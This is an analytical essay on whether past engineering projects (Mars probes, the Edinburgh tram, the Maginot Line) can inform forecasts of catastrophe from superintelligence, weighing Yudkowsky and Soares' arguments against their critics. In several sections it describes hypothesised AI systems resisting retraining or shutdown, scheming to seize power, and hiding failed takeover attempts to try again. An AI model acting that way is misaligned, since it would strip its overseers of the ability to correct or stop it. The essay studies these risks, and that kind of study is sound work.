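# Comparing Advanced AI Development with Past Engineering Projects When Judging Catastrophic Risk

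## What is being compared, and the two questions in dispute

People judging the danger of building AI far more capable than humans often compare the work with older engineering projects, such as space probes, rockets and nuclear reactors. Some use the comparison to estimate how likely the new project is to fail. Others use it to ask whether engineers could learn what they need from small mistakes before they face a catastrophic one. Much of the disagreement about the comparison comes from treating these two questions as one.

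Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. According to The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that the major AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and that success would end life on Earth. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It matters because, as Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic.

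In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) points to Mars probes that NASA lost despite careful testing and a firm grasp of the physics. He argues that AI companies should expect to do worse because they understand their own systems far less well. A typical reply is that no Mars probe could have killed everyone. Yudkowsky agrees that losing a probe was no catastrophe for humanity, because "failure didn't kill your parents, so you're still here to hear about it".

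People agree that none of humanity's many ambitious projects has ended the species, but they draw different conclusions from this. An optimist may take it as evidence that advanced AI probably won't either. A sceptic about forecasting may conclude that the old projects have no bearing on the odds, since none of them resembled this one closely enough. A pessimist may agree that AI is different but see the difference as a reason for concern, because engineers who lost a probe could study what went wrong and build another, whereas nobody would be left to study a failed superintelligence.

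These conclusions depend on two questions. The forecasting question is whether we can use past projects to estimate how likely advanced AI development is to fail. The learning question is whether we can learn enough from earlier errors to get the decisive attempt right.

A person may answer yes to the forecasting question and no to the learning question, or the reverse. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows the odds exactly but can learn nothing from earlier tickets that would help with this one. A theatre company with a wholly new kind of show has no record of similar shows to consult, but it can still rehearse. Yudkowsky's position is close to the lottery buyer's. He thinks the history of engineering gives good reason to expect failure, and he doubts that experiments on weaker systems will teach enough to prevent it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*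 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that past events cannot supply a probability of extinction from AI, although past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insight. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, expects experiments and trial and error to teach a great deal about alignment. A person can consistently agree with both of these positions, and would then answer no to the forecasting question and yes, or at least probably, to the learning question.

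The learning question is largely about whether developers can learn enough from weaker AI systems, since nearly everyone in the debate accepts that these systems teach something. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compares this to a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent. A friend who replies that selling paintings brings in money has said something true but has not answered the question. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates three claims that are often combined: that developers must get the decisive attempt right, that they cannot learn from failure, and that they cannot learn enough beforehand in similar situations where less is at stake. The moon landing shows that the first claim can be true when the third is false. The engineers had to get the landing right when the time came, and they did so after a long period of work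 in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed.

The two questions are connected in one respect. What developers learn in advance changes the chance that they fail, so a forecast that ignores this learning may be badly wrong. The AI researcher Sam Marks raises this objection in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He expects work on weaker systems to change the overall probability of catastrophe substantially, and he thinks Yudkowsky models that effect poorly in his writing.

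### Forecasting from the case and forecasting from similar cases

Four terms recur in arguments about the forecasting question, and a story about a textbook illustrates all of them. In *The outside view*, Collins retells the story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team preparing a curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. Kahneman asked everyone in the room to write down how long a draft would take. Everyone, including the team's curriculum expert, gave an answer between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged the present team to be slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

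The estimates of 18 to 30 months came from an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details and workings of the case itself. The expert's recollection supplied an *outside view*, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases. The teams he remembered formed the *reference class*, the past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one to inform the forecast. A *base rate* is the share of the reference class that had a given outcome. Here the base rate of never finishing was about 40%.

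The outside view can do better even though it leaves out nearly everything known about the project. Each particular mishap is unlikely, so planners reasonably leave it out of the schedule, but a large project has many opportunities for mishaps. If there were twenty independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. The record of past teams already includes such troubles, whether or not anyone could have named them in advance. The story is only an illustration, because the expert's figures came from memory and people retell it partly because the outside view turned out so well.

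In the exchange about Mars, someone who counts lost probes and expects superintelligence to go similarly takes an outside view. Someone who reasons from how developers train present AI systems, and from how those systems behave in tests, takes an inside view. Most people in the debate use both. The outside view has a difficulty that the textbook story doesn't show, which is that the base rate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. In an example from a comment on Richard Hanania's site, the base rate for human extinction is about 0% if the class is major inventions and about 100% if it is species that met a more intelligent successor.

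A base rate is a frequency, which is fairly easy to interpret. If 40% of teams never finished, anyone with the records could count them. "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction" is harder to interpret, despite its similar form, because extinction will happen once or not at all and the statement doesn't specify what the 10% is a share of.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) point out in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* that even a weather forecast such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" does not specify the class of events it refers to. They asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase meant. Meteorologists mean that rain follows on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority gave that answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time,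 and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

A rain forecaster can clear up the confusion by naming the class of days the forecast refers to. There have been many days like today, and somebody can look up how many of them came before a wet one. A forecaster of human extinction has no comparable collection of cases, so the number expresses how strongly that person believes extinction will happen, and the outcome will do little to test it. If humanity survives, someone who said 1% and someone who said 30% can both say they thought survival more likely than not. Such a figure may still summarise careful thinking, and readers can usefully ask which past cases it rests on, if any, and how much of it is judgement about the case itself.

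### "First" and "critical" are separate properties

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) discusses what people will have to work with on "the first critical try", a phrase people still use when discussing the learning question. The phrase combines two properties, being first and being critical, that often occur separately.

An attempt is a *first try* to the degree that it differs in important ways from all earlier attempts. It is a *critical try* if its failure would be irrecoverable, so that those who bear the failure cannot try again. A try is therefore always critical for someone in particular. The capsule in the table below comes from another comment under Yudkowsky's essay, by a writer whom others there call Daniel. The toaster is Yudkowsky's own example of the luxury that most engineers enjoy.

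| Attempt | How far is it a first try? | For whom is it critical? |
|---|---|---|
| A new design of toaster | Largely, since nobody has built this design before | Nobody. If the design has a flaw, the engineer builds another |
| A crewed capsule identical to ten that returned safely | Hardly at all. Only the astronauts are different | Its crew |
| A new type of Mars probe | Largely. Engineers build it for a new mission and cannot fully reproduce the journey on Earth | The mission, and people who have staked part of a career on it. Not humanity |
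| Superintelligence, as its critics see it | Largely. It differs from every weaker system in ways that matter | Everyone |

The Mars probe resembles superintelligence in the middle column but not in the right-hand column, which is why the two people in the exchange talk past each other. A lost probe kills nobody, and the space agency survives to build the next one. This matters a great deal for what happens after the loss, but much less for whether the probe works. Whether a valve leaks does not depend on who would be harmed. The stakes may affect the odds indirectly, since people tend to take more care when more depends on the result, but that is a claim about organisations and needs its own evidence.

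Calling an attempt critical does not mean it is likely to fail. Carlsmith gives the example of a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. The sip is a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about it because poison is so improbable. He makes the same point about a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. Misjudging its safety could in principle end humanity, but the experiment may still be perfectly reasonable if the existing evidence makes an eruption extremely unlikely. Critics of superintelligence are alarmed by the combination of an attempt that is both critical and largely a first try with the independent reasons they see to think the problem is hard.

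Some participants in the LessWrong discussion doubt that the label "one-shot" adds anything. One objects that extinction is irreversible by definition, so the label would apply to every extinction risk, including an approaching asteroid. Another replies that a critical try is one where the act of trying is likely to prevent further attempts. By that definition, an asteroid mostly sets a time limit. If a mission to deflect it fails early enough, engineers can observe what happened and send a second. A shield close to the Earth would probably allow only one try, since nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Critics liken superintelligence to the shield because a hostile system could stop people from building a corrected one.

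It also matters what counts as one attempt. A company that makes athletic shoes can design a bad shoe and then a better one many times over, but the company as a whole usually gets one chance, because at some point the money runs out. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who say that AI developers will make, and survive, plenty of small mistakes. They will, and the larger project can still be critical. But the company's early shoes may teach it exactly what it needs to survive, so having one overall attempt does not settle how much the smaller ones are worth.

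A single success may not end the danger, though the phrase "one shot" can suggest that it does. Carlsmith notes that developers may face further one-shot attempts, for instance when they build a still more powerful system. Daniel expects several and shows how quickly the risk accumulates. If each attempt has a two-thirds chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at two is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, which makes failure slightly more likely than success. Independence is a strong assumption, because developers who succeed once may have learned something that helps the next time, or they may carry the same hidden error from one system to the next.

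The last row of the table describes what critics believe, and people dispute both of its entries. Marks holds that the value of earlier work depends partly on how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones, and so on how far the decisive attempt really is a first try. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim never to let a single AI system be in a position to kill everyone and take over, though he considers it harder to rule out a group of systems that could do so together. Daniel, who is much more pessimistic than either, also thinks developers could change both conditions. In Daniel's view, tests in conditions very close to real use would make the decisive attempt less of a first try, and layers of monitoring and redundancy would make a failure less likely to be catastrophic.

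## The case for forecasting from past projects

Psychologists and researchers who study large projects argue that planners in every field tend to see their own project as a special case, that they are usually wrong, and that their forecasts are worse as a result. Most of the evidence comes from the budgets of railway, road and software projects. People who regard superintelligence as unlike anything engineers have built before often conclude that past projects can't help them estimate its chances, and this argument is a reply to them.

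### The planning fallacy

Scientists and writers regularly underestimate how long their work will take, even after years of missing deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for doing so.

They traced the error to the inside view, in which people rely mainly on what they know about the case itself, even when that knowledge is limited and unreliable, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. Adding a safety margin rarely corrects the forecast, because people don't move far enough from their original figure. As a result, according to Buehler et al. (1994), people can believe that their predictions are usually unrealistic and still make an optimistic one about the next task.

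Anything that makes a project seem unique strengthens this tendency, including, according to Kahneman and Tversky, knowing the case in detail and being deeply involved in it. The people closest to a project may therefore be the least inclined to look at others. The wording of the question also matters. A planner who is asked what a new product will cost to develop starts listing components, but one who is asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget is more likely to think of other products that did. Percentages also make very different projects comparable, since an overrun depends partly on how realistically people plan, and planners in different technologies have much in common.

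Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to discard what they know about the case. They proposed a correction that gives it as much weight as it has earned. Suppose a publisher's impression of a book suggests sales of 12,000, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that, given two manuscripts, he can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they convert his success rate to a scale on which guessing scores zero and perfect foresight scores one: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. His forecast should then move 60% of the way from the average to his impression:

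4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

A publisher with no ability to tell winners from losers should predict 4,000 for every book.

The two psychologists said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedures. They also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with almost no relevant record, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. In such cases, they wrote, an expert has to rely on the details of the case alone.

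### A procedure, and a tram line in Edinburgh

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, presented the first practical use of a procedure built on this work, called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, for example how many projects overran their budgets and by how much.
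3. Place the new project in the distribution and adjust its estimate accordingly.

The forecaster makes no attempt to predict what will go wrong, because the final costs of the older projects already reflect such troubles.

Flyvbjerg's records showed average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, after adjusting for inflation. He found no improvement over the 70 years the data covered. He thinks this counts against blaming poor data and models alone, because the resulting errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates and shrink as methods improve. He blames optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, where promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval.

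The first use came in October 2004, when the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the budget for a proposed Edinburgh tram line, Line 2, for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The line's promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. Ove Arup used a class of 46 rail projects, in which half had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. The third step is then to multiply the base cost to allow for overruns of that size.

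| Budget for Line 2 | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter's estimate | £255m + £64m | about £320m |
| Even chance of staying within budget | £255m × 1.40 | £357m |
| 80% chance of staying within budget | £255m × 1.57 | £400m |

If Line 2 was typical of the class, the promoter's budget was more likely than not too small. Arup thought even the higher figures might be too low, because the plans were still at an early stage.

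The later history of the tram shows how planners can use the procedure and still arrive at an optimistic figure. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, found that in 2005 the planners treated the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road projects. This gave them a starting allowance of 44% for optimism. They cut it to 24%, arguing that they were managing risks well, and later replaced it with their own risk analysis. The final business case of 2007 contained a 15% allowance, which they expected to be enough nine times out of ten.

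The tram overran by 52% in real terms, between the 40% and 57% marks for rail projects, which made it fairly ordinary for its class. This isn't a direct test of the 2004 forecast, since the 2007 business case covered a different phase of the scheme, and one project could not validate a distribution. Flyvbjerg was also judging planners' neglect of data he had helped to compile. But the episode shows that planners can return to the inside view at two points, when they choose the class and when they explain why their project will do better than the rest of it.

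### Projects that feel unique

In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later examined whether managers who think their project is incomparable get worse results. They define uniqueness bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as singular. They approached 365 organisations, of which 34 supplied records for 1,365 completed IT projects. They interviewed the leaders of 219 of these projects, who rated from one to ten their agreement with the statement "This project is unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with ..." The researchers measured performance by comparing final results with the estimates on file when the organisation decided to invest.

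The researchers had usable cost data for 167 projects. Each additional point on the scale was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun, or about 45 points between the bottom of the scale and the top. They counted an overrun of 76% or more as extreme, and used their model to estimate the risk of one at 1% for projects rated one and 37% for projects rated ten. They found no significant association with delays (108 projects) or with shortfalls in benefits (38 projects), though the benefits sample was small.

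Few of the managers seem to have had good reason to believe their projects were unique. Fifty-nine projects scored seven or more for perceived uniqueness, and the researchers found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for each of them. One manager gave the top score to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. His company already ran the package at nearly 1,000 other sites, but nobody had used it in that country. The researchers conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but this check is not enough to support that conclusion, because they report it only for the high-scoring projects and it found no truly unique project to compare with the others.

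*The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) presented the findings to managers in the *Harvard Business Review* as an analysis of more than 1,300 IT projects. It draws on the same 34 organisations and 219 interviews as the earlier paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper. However, it makes a stronger claim, that "from a statistical perspective" uniqueness bias was the cause of the overruns.

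The data cannot establish that, because the leaders gave their ratings after the projects had finished, and someone whose budget has doubled may decide in hindsight that the project was unlike any other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that they cannot rule this out statistically, though they think other psychological research makes it the less likely explanation. Difficulty could also produce both results, because a hard project may feel unique and cost more than expected whatever its leader believes. Projects with many unknowns, complex processing and shifting requirements received higher uniqueness ratings. The researchers reply that none of these features helped to explain extreme overruns once they had accounted for perceived uniqueness. However, in a fuller model in their appendix, unknowns in the design were still modestly associated with extreme overruns. A better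 test would ask leaders for their ratings before the work began and follow the projects to completion.

A forecaster can make some use of the association without knowing its cause. For example, a funder could set aside more money for any project whose leader calls it unique, whether that belief causes the problems or only accompanies them. But this too assumes that leaders would have given the same ratings at the start of the project.

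Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise dividing a project with no obvious analogue into parts that have one. A project leader at an international bank told them how this worked for large IT programmes that had seemed unique. A team planning to move a live system could ask people who had moved one before, and a team that needed a test environment could find out how long others had waited for theirs. An AI developer could similarly find records for building data centres or protecting computer networks. It would be much harder to find records outside AI that help predict whether a system more capable than its makers will pursue the goals they intended.

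Dividing a project also has drawbacks. The planner has to put the parts back together, and the separate records for each part may not show failures caused by how the parts interact. Kahneman and Tversky warned that breaking a total into components encourages the inside view. Forecasts for the parts are therefore safer when the planner also checks them against the outcomes of whole projects, even if those projects are only loosely comparable.

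Flyvbjerg once declined to help a Swedish official estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear reactors. Almost nobody had carried out a planned programme of this kind, so he thought there was nothing to compare it with. The official suggested using the overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, reasoning that decommissioning could hardly be less risky than work people had been doing for centuries. Sweden adopted the approach, which let the government begin collecting money from the nuclear industry and adjust the payments as it learned more.

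### What researchers have confirmed

Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for government-sponsored transport projects, and Denmark soon followed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Cranfield University, covers 61 articles. Most of the comparisons in them favour the method over conventional estimates, especially early in a project. In a study of 420 completed public buildings in Turkey, for instance, it improved on the original cost estimates. In related work on Turkish buildings, other statistical methods outperformed it once the design was complete. Another team found that the method beat two standard techniques only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

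Other results were less favourable. A researcher who followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner found that the method did not improve the estimates, and argued that politics had shaped the whole estimation process. Iceland's road authority had little need for the method because its forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, and would not have improved economic performance overall.

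Researchers have proposed many hybrids of the method with other techniques, but have tested most of them on only a few projects or in a narrow setting. Nobody has shown convincingly that projects finish within their enlarged budgets, since contractors may simply spend the extra money. Planners who expect an upward correction may also lower their first estimate to cancel it out. Nobody appears to have measured how much the forecast would vary if different managers chose the reference class, a question Cantarelli and colleagues raise.

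Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Some of the critics whom Cantarelli and colleagues discuss blame complexity and honest error more than bias. The cause may not matter much for a budget forecast, provided that overruns continue at the old rate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the outside view covers even "unknown unknowns", because whatever surprised earlier planners is already in their results. The critics raise a more serious objection here, that nobody can model true uncertainty in advance. Past results include many events that no planner foresaw, but only events of the kinds and sizes that those projects encountered.

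### From overruns to disasters

The evidence for the method concerns cost, schedule and benefits. A tram that goes 50% over budget can still open, and an auditor can measure the overrun. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged much the same about their own procedure, but argued that a forecaster who tries to catch the rare exception will raise many false alarms. Accepting some misses to avoid false alarms is sensible for a publisher, but much less attractive when the exception is an irrecoverable failure, because one miss could do more harm than any number of false alarms.

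To forecast disasters in the same way, an analyst would need a class of past projects that includes disasters, and survivors to record them. Such records exist for dams and ships but could never exist for human extinction. The class would also have to be large. In a class of 46 projects, each project is about 2% of the total, so an analyst can see roughly what happens to the worst fifth but cannot distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

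Using the existing data on overruns to forecast disasters also requires assuming that the causes of ordinary overruns lead to disasters. This is plausible in some cases. A planner who forgets to allow for strikes may also overlook a way for the machine to fail, and *The Uniqueness Trap* attributes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to NASA's inside view of its own risks. But a project can also go over budget because its engineers stopped to fix a dangerous fault, so an overrun can accompany greater safety. In the IT study, perceived uniqueness was associated with higher costs but not with longer delays. Since the pattern may not extend from money to time even within the same set of projects, an analyst needs separate evidence before extending it to catastrophe.

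The Swedish official's minimum doesn't solve this problem. He used cost overruns on one kind of work to set a minimum for overruns on another kind, which he had reason to think was riskier. The percentage by which projects exceed their budgets doesn't give a minimum for the probability that a project will kill people.

A closer counterpart to a cost overrun would be the gap between the failure rate engineers predicted and the actual rate. An analyst could compare this gap across very different technologies, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested doing with budgets, but would need many safety predictions recorded in advance. Kahneman and Tversky reported a similar gap for ordinary quantities. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature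 did not make this error, which Kahneman and Tversky credited to the repetition of the task and the feedback after each forecast. Anyone forecasting the outcome of building superintelligence has no such feedback, which is a reason to distrust very confident predictions about it, including predictions of disaster.

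## The case that space probes and reactors are the right comparison

Cost overruns are a poor guide to disasters, so Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence with a narrower group of projects, such as space probes and nuclear reactors, in which one fault can destroy everything. They do this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Yudkowsky develops the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. They argue that engineers can name the features that make these projects hard, and that superintelligence has them to a greater degree.

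Yudkowsky calls these features "curses", after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. Five of them matter most here:

- **Inaccessibility:** engineers cannot reach the thing to repair it once it is in use.
- **Novelty:** the project is largely a first try.
- **Rapidity:** trouble develops faster than people can respond.
- **Narrow margins:** a small departure from the plan is enough to cause failure.
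- **Ruin:** the project is a critical try.

In his view, good engineering counteracts these features but never removes them. Similarly, wings hold an aeroplane up without reducing its weight, so it will fall if they stop working.

### Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars on 20 July 1976. The mission required at least 90 days of data from the surface, and the lander worked for more than six years. By 1982 its battery was deteriorating. Nobody could replace it, but the designers had expected problems of this general kind and had built the lander to accept new software by radio.

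According to Yudkowsky, engineers sent the lander a software update on 11 November 1982. The lander had been running its battery for a fixed time after each charge, and the update was supposed to stop the discharge at a minimum voltage instead. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have corrected the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing and regain contact, but failed.

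The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, confirmed the month of the loss and several months of failed attempts to restore contact in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). Yudkowsky gets one detail wrong. He writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, the companion craft circling Mars, but JPL had announced the end of the orbiter's mission two years before the loss, in *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980). By 1982 the lander was transmitting directly to Earth, according to *Viking 1 shuts down* on the website theLogBook. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the lander needed a correctly aimed antenna either way.

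Engineers can fix many faults through a repair channel, but not a fault that disables the channel itself. Developers today can correct an AI system by retraining it or switching it off, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be able to resist both.

Still, Viking 1 is an odd example of failure, since it lasted about 25 times as long as specified. The mistake was also ordinary. A commenter under the essay asks why nobody caught it by testing the update on a replica on Earth, and another replies that the engineers were short of time because batteries of that type do not survive complete discharge. The case shows that a repair channel can be fragile, but not that projects beyond the reach of repair usually fail.

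### Mars Observer

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was a leak during the long flight that a change to the flight plan made dangerous.

The probe carried fuel and oxidiser in separate tanks. Before a major manoeuvre, controllers had to open valves to pressurise the tanks with helium, which would push the two liquids out to mix and ignite in a controlled way. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the team left this step until arrival because they expected no major manoeuvre on the way and the tanks held enough pressure for small corrections. *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (American Institute of Physics) states that the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch.

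NASA appointed an investigation board under Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory. AIP quotes its conclusions, and the company that built the probe's camera summarises them in Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*. The board thought this sequence most likely:

1. During the eleven-month flight, oxidiser leaked through check valves, which should let fluid pass in one direction only.
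2. When controllers pressurised the tanks, the oxidiser met fuel inside titanium tubing, ignited and burst it.
3. Helium and fuel escaped unevenly from under the thermal blanket and made the probe spin.
4. The spin put the probe into a contingency mode, which interrupted its stored commands, so it never switched its transmitter back on.

Controllers had turned the transmitter off to protect it during pressurisation, so nobody has data from the moment of failure. Coffey told reporters there was "no hard evidence to investigate", according to another Los Angeles Times (1994) report. The board compared 60 scenarios and reached its conclusion by elimination. NASA (1993) also listed a failed pressure regulator as a potential cause. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that a separate JPL board weighted the explanations slightly differently but reached the same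 general conclusions.

Yudkowsky gives much the same explanation and rightly calls it a best guess. However, he places the explosion at the engine restart, whereas the board placed the rupture earlier, during pressurisation.

Yudkowsky uses the case to show how many advantages NASA had. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. They knew the relevant physical laws, had a good quantitative understanding of fairly simple machinery, and had planned the mission for years. He accepts that the probe would have failed much sooner without these advantages. But a ground test could not fully reproduce a slow leak during eleven months of weightlessness.

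The details of the investigation suggest that a new project can fail because a familiar part is used in unfamiliar conditions, which is a more specific lesson than that first attempts are difficult. The probe was new, but the part that probably failed was its propulsion system. *First Pictures* (2023), on the spaceflight blog Drew Ex Machina, reports that this system came from an Earth-orbiting satellite and that its designers had never intended it to spend months in space before pressurisation.

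This partly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the engineers relied on experience that no longer applied, but it also makes the failure look more avoidable than he suggests. The team knew it had postponed pressurisation, and a reviewer who asked how the delay would affect the valves might have found the danger. In *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996), NASA later advised engineers to separate the pressurisation system from the tanks.

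### What the comparison claims

Yudkowsky's claim about Mars Observer is that learning beforehand took place and was not enough. He extends it to AI in three steps:

1. NASA understood its probe well and tested it in conditions fairly close to those in space, yet the remaining differences were enough to destroy it.
2. AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood its probe.
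3. The change from an AI system that could not kill everyone to one that could is greater than the change from a test chamber to space.

Yudkowsky concludes that what developers learn from safe experiments probably won't hold once AI systems are dangerous. The book makes the same argument by dividing AI development into a "before", when systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to their goals, and an "after", when they could do both. All testing has to happen in the "before" period. Yudkowsky also compares the problem to lending money. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

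The argument depends heavily on the third step, and the two probes provide no evidence for it. Yudkowsky considers that step so obvious that he calls the opposite view "incredibly stupid". Several commenters reply that the essay does little to show how large the change is.

A superintelligence may also fail very differently from a probe. A probe usually fails by ceasing to work, and an AI system that did the same would be harmless. The chance of catastrophe on a given attempt is the chance of a serious fault multiplied by the chance that such a fault is irrecoverable. If the first were 50% and the second 10%, the chance of catastrophe would be 5%. Experience with probes may help us estimate the first number but not the second. One commenter similarly suggests that the crux is how often a failure of alignment produces a system that schemes to seize power, rather than one that cheats on its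 tasks or behaves erratically. Yudkowsky accepts that minor errors are possible, but he expects serious errors in something vastly smarter than humanity to be lethal. That expectation comes from his view of superintelligence, so he would need to defend it without relying on the comparison with probes.

Some critics object to arguing from analogies at all. The AI start-up Mechanize complains in an essay that the book uses parables in place of a theory that evidence could refute. In one parable, captive dragons would roast their keepers on reaching maturity, however slowly they grew. Mechanize replies that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether their growth rate would affect how safe people could make them. The LessWrong user S.K., who reposted the essay with comments, answers that the metaphors hurt how the argument is received more than they hurt its relevance.

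The probes are better evidence than the dragons because they existed, and anyone can check what happened to them. But Mechanize is right that the comparison is difficult to test. A successful probe would not refute it, since Yudkowsky expects some to succeed, and neither would a well-behaved AI system that was too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky's third step is easier to test, at least in part. Researchers could predict how well a safety method will hold when they move it to a more capable system, then check the result. This would give some evidence about the later change that concerns him, though only by extrapolation.

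### Examples chosen because they failed

Yudkowsky chose cases in which something went wrong. A commenter points out that a better understanding of one component, such as a valve, might realistically have saved each project, and that the essay would then have needed "another failed example". With enough past projects to choose from, an author can find some that failed despite careful work.

A single failure is enough to show that physics, testing and professional care do not guarantee success. It cannot show how often they are insufficient. Yudkowsky himself refers to space probes as succeeding more often than not, and he notes that reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for years before one exploded. Someone selecting successes could begin with a component of the Parker Solar Probe. Its engineers could not try out the exact device in the Sun's outer atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there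 on its first real attempt. This example comes from the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who largely shares Yudkowsky's worries, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

Concluding that a new project will *probably* fail requires either the failure rate among similar projects, with successes counted, or an argument from the details of the project itself. Yudkowsky relies mostly on the details. The probes make his reasons easier to understand, but they add little evidence that AI development will fail.

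### The Maginot Line and the side that won

Yudkowsky's third historical case is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France began building in 1929 to defend against Germany. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to send troops. In 1940 German forces crossed it quickly, and France fell. Yudkowsky argues that although France had learned from the First World War and fought many separate battles in the Second, it had only one chance at the war as a whole.

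One commenter, citing the historian Bret Devereaux and other writers on military history, says this account repeats a popular misunderstanding. According to the commenter, the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle. The fortifications did their job, but the army lost the battle, and French planners had underestimated what defeat would cost. Someone replied that high command had dismissed war games showing the danger in the Ardennes. Even if the wider plan failed rather than the fortifications, France could not fight the campaign again.

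Another commenter raises a more important problem for the argument, which is that Germany also had only one attempt and its plan worked. In a war between equal sides, each has about a 50% chance of winning, so having a single attempt does not by itself make failure likely. It mostly removes the advantage that the stronger side gets from repetition. For example, a player who wins 60% of individual games against an opponent will win a best-of-five match about 68% of the time.

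The same commenter thinks having only one attempt is especially dangerous when the safe tests differ from the real conditions and the task is also hard in itself. In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that the conditions differ but says much less about why alignment is hard, which he discusses elsewhere. The commenter broadly agrees with him that it is hard, but thinks many people disagree on this point.

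The comparison with war also raises the question of whether an AI system trying to take over would face the same problem as its makers. Commenters disagree. One argues that the system might hide a failed attempt and try another plan, whereas people who lost control would get no second chance. Another worries that a series of clumsy attempts would persuade people that such systems are harmless, while later systems learned from the mistakes.

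### How AI differs from nuclear technology

On the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* with "Yes", and list ten ways superintelligence looks harder to manage than nuclear weapons.

| Subject | How nuclear weapons differ from superintelligence, according to Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|
| The technology itself | Weapons are not smarter than humanity, do not copy themselves, do not improve themselves and do not make plans |
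| Scientific understanding | Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it |
| The worst outcome | A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild |
| Business and production | No venture-backed companies are multiplying the world's stockpile by ten each year, and a weapon is hard to copy |
| Public and political attitudes | People agree that the weapons kill, and major powers work to avoid nuclear war |

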